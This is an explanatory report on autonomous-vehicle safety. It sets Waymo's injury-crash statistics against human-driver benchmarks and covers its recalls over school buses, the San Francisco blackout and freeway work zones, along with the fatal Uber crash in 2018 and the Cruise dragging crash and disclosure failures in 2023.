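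Location makes a larger difference. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Crash rates also vary within a city. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their overall rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. The benchmark for a taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre should be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into a grid of small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each by its own mileage there.

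It cannot do the same for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages that do not separate night from day. This probably biases the comparison against Waymo if its taxis do a larger share of their driving after dark than other cars do. Teoh and colleagues found some sign of this, as 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in darkness, against 27% of those involving human drivers. But a higher crash rate in the dark could produce the same pattern, and no mileage data exist to tell the two apart.

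### What Waymo's figures show

Kusano and colleagues, a Waymo-led team, developed this method in two peer-reviewed studies in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.14 million driverless miles, and Teoh and colleagues give its result as 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. The second extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, sorted the crashes by type and introduced the weighting by location.

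Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million rider-only miles (no human driver or safety monitor in the vehicle). The data run to June 2026 and were still Waymo's latest in late November.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
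| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row is based on about 180 Waymo crashes, so chance could shift the rate by only about 15% either way. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate falls to about 2.6, and Waymo's is still 74% lower.

The figure for serious injuries is much less precise because it is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. Waymo includes a crash in this row only if the police report confirms the injury, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. The count could therefore omit a few serious crashes, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion, since even ten in total would be 83% below the benchmark.

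The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo had 88, about half the expected 169. A cautious car can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

Kai Williams and a colleague examined this pattern in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Of 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, 48 involved another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind, half of them while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In only one of the 78 crashes, a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly have been partly at fault. Waymo's other possible mistakes mostly involved stopping in a bad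 place or for too long. The crash descriptions come from Waymo's own reports, so they are weaker evidence about fault than about who hit whom.

### The insurers' study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a comparison that used a different method. Teoh and two colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records for all driverless-car companies from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and then removed incidents that were off public roads, under manual control, too poorly described or not really crashes, which left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents and included them all, so uncertain cases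 counted against the companies.

Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. It had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports this as 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles. It was slightly higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

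The difference was surprisingly small in San Francisco, where Waymo had 25 crashes, only 35% fewer than the 38 or 39 human drivers would have had. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what gets reported to police may explain this. That would fit the injury figures, in which Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower. The choice of area probably matters too, because the institute's human data cover the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo then operated mainly in the city itself, where the streets are busier.

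These choices have a very large effect. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the institute's is 1.27. Correcting the institute's figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must have another cause, probably location. After weighting, Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest of any of its cities. On the institute's count of all crashes, San Francisco is the worst of the three large cities.

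Waymo counts more of its own crashes as injury crashes than the institute does, because it includes minor alleged injuries. The pairing least favourable to Waymo compares these higher rates with the institute's lower rates for human drivers. Waymo's rate is still 47% below the human rate in San Francisco, 50% below in Los Angeles and 58% below in Phoenix. The periods do not match, so these are not estimates of Waymo's real advantage. They do suggest that its rate is lower than that of human drivers, though how much lower depends heavily on the benchmark.

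The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because it uses the company's mileage and crash descriptions, and two of its authors had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on guidelines for such comparisons. It was also still a preprint. But the institute used its own method for deciding which crashes count, and choosing that method would give a company the most room to favour itself.

### Objections to the comparison

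Waymo wrote its own safety studies, which is a reason to doubt them. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report these crashes to NHTSA, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. This is a good answer for the crash counts, but there is no equivalent check on the mileage. Insurance claims provide another test that does not rely on police reports. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering about 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

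Another objection is that average human drivers are too low a standard, since they include people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo's claims were still 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for injury. Nobody can make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles they drive. Waymo argues that the average is the right baseline for measuring what happens when its cars join existing traffic. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and note that beating the average does not make a service "safe".

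The comparison also covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate result, and regular freeway service stopped for more than two months in 2026. Its record on surface streets is weak evidence about freeways, where speeds are higher and a stopped car is far more dangerous.

Waymo's safety comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the comparison excludes the crash. The rule is fair in one sense, because police data also leave out human drivers who cause a crash without being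 hit. But if driverless cars cause more such crashes than people do, by stopping in strange places, the comparison will not show it.

Finally, an empty car has fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved an empty car, and that 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Empty cars therefore account for some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

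### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result, but a rough calculation is still possible.

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles with human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths. At the higher rate, the minimum distance needed without a fatal crash falls from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 136 million. Waymo has driven twice that distance, though not necessarily without a fatal crash.

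The institute's researchers found no fatal crashes involving a driverless car up to the end of 2024, but their data cover less than a fifth of Waymo's present mileage. For the period to June 2026, Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. It reports about three such crashes in total, so it counted at most three fatal ones. Human drivers would on average have been in six fatal crashes over the same distance. The table shows what each possible number of fatal crashes would imply.

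| Fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo | Chance that human drivers would have had so few | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 15% | 2.9 |

Zero or one fatal crash would support the claim that Waymo is involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Two or three would not quite support it, although Waymo's estimated rate would still be well below the human rate. The human rate may also be too easy to beat, because it includes fast main roads, where crashes are more often fatal, and is not weighted to the streets Waymo uses.

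If Waymo reduces deaths by a large margin, it may not take long to show it. Waymo was adding 50 million miles every quarter by October 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace it would pass 500 million miles in the second half of 2027. Human drivers would be in about 11 fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo would be in about two if its reduction in deaths matches its 82% reduction in injuries, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. Kalra and Paddock estimate that detecting a reduction of only 20% would take 11 billion miles, which Waymo would need 55 years to drive at its present pace.

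### Growth, and the empty miles

Waymo's service stayed small for several years after it opened near Phoenix in 2020. The company was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. It had passed 400,000 a week by February 2026 and reached 500,000 in ten cities by late March, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report on the company's announcement.

Waymo's target was one million rides a week by the end of 2026. In September Hubbard put California, which has two of the company's largest markets, at a record 357,000 driverless rides a week. That was only 8% above the state's previous peak in April, when Waymo provided about 330,000 weekly rides in California and perhaps 170,000 in the rest of the country. To reach a million with California at its September level, Waymo would need about 640,000 rides a week elsewhere, nearly four times as many as in the spring. New cities were adding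 rides, but growing that much in nine months would be difficult.

From the second to the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18%, but its rides fell by 3%. The share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for service in new areas, and that it had only partly returned to freeways.

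Empty miles also complicate the safety comparison. Waymo calculates its crash rate over all its miles, but a passenger who switches from driving to Waymo causes extra driving between rides. If 47.9% of miles are empty, a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles becomes about 1.29 per million miles with a rider. That is 66% below the human benchmark of 3.77, compared with 82% before the adjustment. The adjustment is slightly unfair to Waymo, because it applies one state's share of empty miles in an unusually high quarter to Waymo's whole record, and human taxi drivers cover empty miles too.

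By late 2026, Waymo was operating in most of the largest cities in the American South and West, 16 years after Google's cars completed their ten test routes and six years after the first public driverless service. Launches in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September brought its total to 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars by June, according to figures from a recall (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

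## Waymo's failures with school buses, power cuts and freeway work zones

Waymo issued the June 2026 recall because its cars had driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. The cars hit nothing and hurt nobody, so the incidents do not affect Waymo's injury rates, which compare well with those of human drivers. Most of Waymo's other trouble with regulators between September 2025 and November 2026 also came from incidents that do not affect those rates. The main exception is a collision with a child in Santa Monica.

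### School buses

Drivers in Texas and Georgia, as in other states, must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus has finished loading. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By early January, Austin's school district knew of 20 illegal passes by Waymos since the start of the school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

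Waymo explained the cause that December in a defect notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before the December recall. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations and no collisions.

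The patch did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, reports that three other cars passed the bus before the Waymo asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it. The software had correctly stopped and requested help, but the agent gave the wrong answer, which was a different cause from the one the November patch addressed.

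In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and Waymo is cited only if a camera or police officer catches the car. The number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met, and the share they passed illegally, would be a better test.

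The same figures would allow a comparison with human drivers, who may be no better. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the recall notice doesn't include a rate. Even a comparison favourable to Waymo might not satisfy NHTSA, which has to decide whether a product has a defect and whether the maker has fixed it.

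### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a fire caused a major blackout in San Francisco. When the traffic lights went dark, Waymos stopped at them and blocked the streets. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, and that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars after Waymo shut down the service. These figures come from a news summary, so they are weaker evidence than an official finding, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists the stoppage among Waymo's failures.

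Waymo said at the time that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm. In the blackout, many cars asked at once and the answers came late. Waymo's roughly 70 agents can keep up on a normal day, but if 500 cars each ask a question at the same time and each takes a minute to answer, the agents need about seven minutes to answer them all. Each car may then reach another dark signal a few streets later.

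A Level 4 system is supposed to stop safely when in doubt. This works well when one car has a fault, but when dozens of cars stop at junctions in the same hour, they become a hazard. Waymo's crash statistics would not include a stationary car that nobody hits, even if a patient waits 40 minutes for an ambulance stuck behind it.

Waymo promised to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights are out. Simulation can test part of that fix, but it can't easily reproduce the queue for remote agents or the traffic of a whole city. CBS News also reports that Waymos disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, so crowding remained a problem even without a power cut.

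### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school. She had got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet outside a 15 mph school zone, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The girl fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

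Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's fast reaction spared her a much worse injury.

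The model covers only how the car reacted, however. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car should have driven more cautiously before the girl appeared. A rough calculation from Waymo's own figures suggests that driving slightly slower, within the 15 mph limit, would have avoided the collision. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a fall of 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that began braking at the same point from below about 15.9 mph (the square root of 253) would have stopped before reaching her.

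Waymo's injury statistics would count this crash, but it would add only one to about 180, and readers could not tell from the total whether the car had reacted well or approached too fast. The federal investigators' account is preliminary and does not assign a cause. Waymo has not announced a fix specific to the collision.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Another Waymo engineer warned that construction and police activity can differ on freeways and that collisions there are more severe. Construction and police activity both caused problems for Waymo within a year.

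| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymos drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates its cars, and begins returning them to freeways on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three Waymos enter a closed work zone on US 101 near Burlingame |
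| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymos from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall for closed freeway lanes, with no software remedy ready |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the spring entries into freeway work zones. Sometimes the software failed to recognize the work zone. At other times it gave too much weight to avoiding another freeway hazard and drove the car between the cones. The June update was meant to correct both faults and make the car slow down when it might be in a work zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and allowed remote agents to help more once a car was inside one.

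Within months, the repair had failed in its main purpose. The November recall notice lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" and that the new incidents happened despite the earlier restriction and fixes. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the suspension also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

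The ban and the suspension were still in place at the end of November 2026. The DMV will review them when Waymo shows that its cars can handle work zones and emergency vehicles. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that the recall covered all 4,488 cars in the fleet. Waymo's remedy is to keep the cars off freeways until the software is ready.

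Waymo's published safety comparison would not include any of these failures, partly because it excludes freeways and partly because nobody crashed. Waymo stresses that the November incidents on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions, but that proves little about how dangerous such incidents are. The two recall notices describe at least 24 incidents. If 24 independent incidents pass without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one is still about 12% per incident. These incidents were far from independent, so the real bound is higher. A regulator responsible for the safety of road crews could reasonably refuse to wait for more incidents to measure the risk more precisely.

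### One fault in every car

Of the 13 work-zone entries that Waymo described in the spring, 12 happened on two days. Each car that reached the Bay Area closure on 18 May ran the same software, so it could make the same mistake. When a human driver mistakenly enters a work zone, that is little evidence of what the next driver will do.

Engineers call this correlated failure. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling on any given day. If the stalls are independent, about three cars stall a day, and more than ten do so only about once in nine years. If a single shared fault causes every stall, all 3,000 cars stop together on one day in a thousand and none stop on the other days. Both cases average three stalls a day, but a city can tow three cars with little disruption, while 3,000 stalled at once could block its main roads.

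Real cases fall somewhere in between. Every car with the August release had the school-bus fault, but it appeared only when a car met a stopped bus and misjudged what the bus would do. The power cut affected the cars in one city and, through the surge in questions, the remote staff who were supposed to help them. Human errors can also cluster, as when ice covers a road or drivers follow one another past a bus, but people do not all pick up the same bad habit at once, as cars can from a software release.

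This weakens the evidence from a clean record. Waymo's tens of millions of miles before August 2025 could not reveal a fault that its engineers had not yet introduced. A fault that appears only in a blackout can go undetected however many miles the cars drive while the power is on. Releasing new software to a few cars first limits the damage, but it will catch only faults common enough for those cars to encounter.

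A major advantage of shared software is that a good repair also reaches every car. Once the bus patch was ready, Waymo installed it across the fleet in 12 days. Retraining 3,067 human drivers would take longer. But eight weeks passed between the first known bus incident and the end of that update, and for most of that time the cars drove with the fault while children were travelling to and from school.

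### Is self-driving solved?

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that self-driving was "nowhere near done", by which he meant that it had not reached a scale at which people no longer need a driving licence. Waymo does not claim to have reached that scale. The current dispute is over the narrower claim that Waymo can leave its cars to drive themselves in the places where it chooses to run them.

Sceptics first point out that Waymo chooses where its cars drive. It serves 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), and since November it has kept its driverless cars there on surface streets. It also relies on remote assistance, and the power cut and the Austin school bus incident show what can happen when that help is late or wrong.

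Their best argument is that unexpected failures keep occurring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In November it issued another recall over police hand signals. A Waymo had stopped for an officer at a junction, lost sight of him behind passing traffic, moved off and collided with another vehicle, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* and AutoSpies.

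In several of these cases, the car detected what mattered, stopping for the bus and the officer and slowing for the water, but then made the wrong decision about what to do next. Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the first bus incident an "edge case", a term that usually suggests a strange object the software has never seen, but school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day. Training the software on more pictures of buses might not help if the fault lies in how it weighs one rule against another.

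Waymo's defenders reply that a large fleet will encounter almost every situation on the road. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles. Waymo's cars drove about five times that distance every week in early 2026, so they regularly encounter situations that most drivers never see. The number of incidents can rise even as the cars improve. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. This is a fair reply, but a fleet that drives ten times as far must cut its incidents per mile by 90% just to keep the weekly number the same.

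The defenders' other argument, based on the injury record, is strong. If all 24 freeway incidents had ended in injury crashes and been counted in Waymo's statistics, its total would rise from about 180 to 204, and its injury rate would still be 80% below the human benchmark, compared with 82% now. If all 24 had caused serious injuries, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to about 53%. So the incidents do not overturn the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. But 24 crashes into road crews would be a scandal and would barely change the main injury figure, so a regulator cannot rely on that figure to detect this kind of danger.

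Waymo calls the November freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were rare relative to the distance its cars drive, but the same failure had led to a recall five months earlier, so "isolated" is hard to defend. Waymo relies on keeping its cars out of conditions they cannot handle, and it has sometimes discovered those conditions only after a car entered them. It removed flood-prone roads from its service after a car entered water in San Antonio in April 2026, and it withdrew from freeways twice after cars entered work zones. A list of incidents is not enough to rebut the injury data from city streets, but Waymo has published no comparable data for freeways, and it was no longer running its freeway service a year after opening it to the public.

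## Uber and Cruise: two programmes that did not recover from a crash

Waymo kept carrying passengers on city streets through all of these failures. Uber and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, each stopped driving after a single crash, and neither regained its earlier position. Uber was testing its cars with a person at the wheel when one killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise was running a driverless service when one of its cars dragged a woman along the street in 2023.

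### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software was approaching at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

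| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
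| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so each time it reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its human operators to expect such crossings, using dummies that stepped into the road.

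The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Because it was too late for that, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

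The pause probably contributed much less to her death than the car's late recognition of her. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the higher limit Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car identified her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time.

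The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the braking system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking.

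The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but said Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had created the conditions that allowed it. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The few checks they made, over less than a year, had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, kept two, according to Fortune (2019).

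Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had ended in a serious crash, by the rule of three the rate could still have been as high as one in about 17,000 trips. The rate for the software alone could have been higher, because operators had been there to correct its mistakes.

### From Tempe to the sale

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car, and about a year later it still tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had corrected the software faults that the NTSB identified. Rebuilding the organization was slower, and Uber expected to take four to five years to complete its new safety management system.

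In December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving division to Aurora, Urmson's company, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. The deal valued the division at about $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion in 2019. The crash cannot account for all of that fall, since the pandemic had reduced Uber's ridership and the company was disposing of several businesses that lost money. But the crash had set back the division's work on a driverless service, which made its cost harder to justify.

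An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a junction in central San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan drove off. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off with the woman underneath and, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before stopping again.

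Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why. Exponent concluded that the car had accurately tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided, and that the Nissan had knocked her into the car's path. When Cruise released the findings, it explained that the car had then wrongly classified its own collision with her as a side impact. The software was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but it did not recognise this because of an error in its map.

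A Level 4 car should usually pull over when something goes wrong, but in this case doing so put the woman at risk of further injury.

Cruise counted this as the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. If that is right, the mileage is almost no evidence of how its cars behaved after hitting someone, because they had hardly ever done so, and in the one relevant case the car failed. Yet when engineers asked the next day whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify doing so. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

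### What Cruise told the regulators

The most detailed account of the next day comes from an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents.

Cruise's first press statement, at 12:53 a.m., did not mention the dragging because its writers did not know about it. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer reported the dragging in an internal channel with 77 members. More than 100 people joined a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed it, and soon afterwards senior leaders decided not to change the public statement. Well into the afternoon, press staff were still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

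Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed their car and left out the Nissan, whose human driver had hit the woman first. This preoccupation also shaped what they told the government.

In notes written before that morning's call with NHTSA, Cruise's team described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". The team still planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. An engineer played it over a poor home internet connection, and the picture repeatedly froze or went blank. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the whole video within hours.

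The California DMV says the video it saw that day ended at the car's first stop. It says it learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the remaining footage on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel thinks it more likely that Cruise played the full video, or tried to, and the firm found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive. But it could not establish which video the DMV had seen, and it did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that the firm's findings include nothing about GM's internal discussions.

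The disagreement over the video matters less than it might seem, because Cruise accepts that its staff never mentioned the dragging to the DMV. A regulator should not have to find the most important fact about a crash in one corner of a nine-panel video.

On 24 October the California DMV indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then stopped all its driving nationwide. By January its chief executive and several other senior staff had left.

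The fines were small compared with Cruise's losses. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the CPUC's case and $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's, which concerned written crash reports that left out the dragging. In November 2024 it also admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The three payments totalled about $2.1 million, while Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023 alone.

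### Cruise's claims before the crash

Cruise had been expanding quickly. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to extend their driverless services in San Francisco, according to KQED. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says the city had asked for safety requirements first. Cruise also had permits for Phoenix and plans for Austin, Nashville and Dubai. It was preparing a service in Japan with Honda, and news of the suspension broke as GM was announcing that partnership, according to Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023).

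That summer Cruise had bought full-page newspaper advertisements declaring that humans were terrible drivers. In September it said that over its first million driverless miles its cars had been in 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. Even if that figure was accurate, a million miles was far too few to support a claim about severe crashes.

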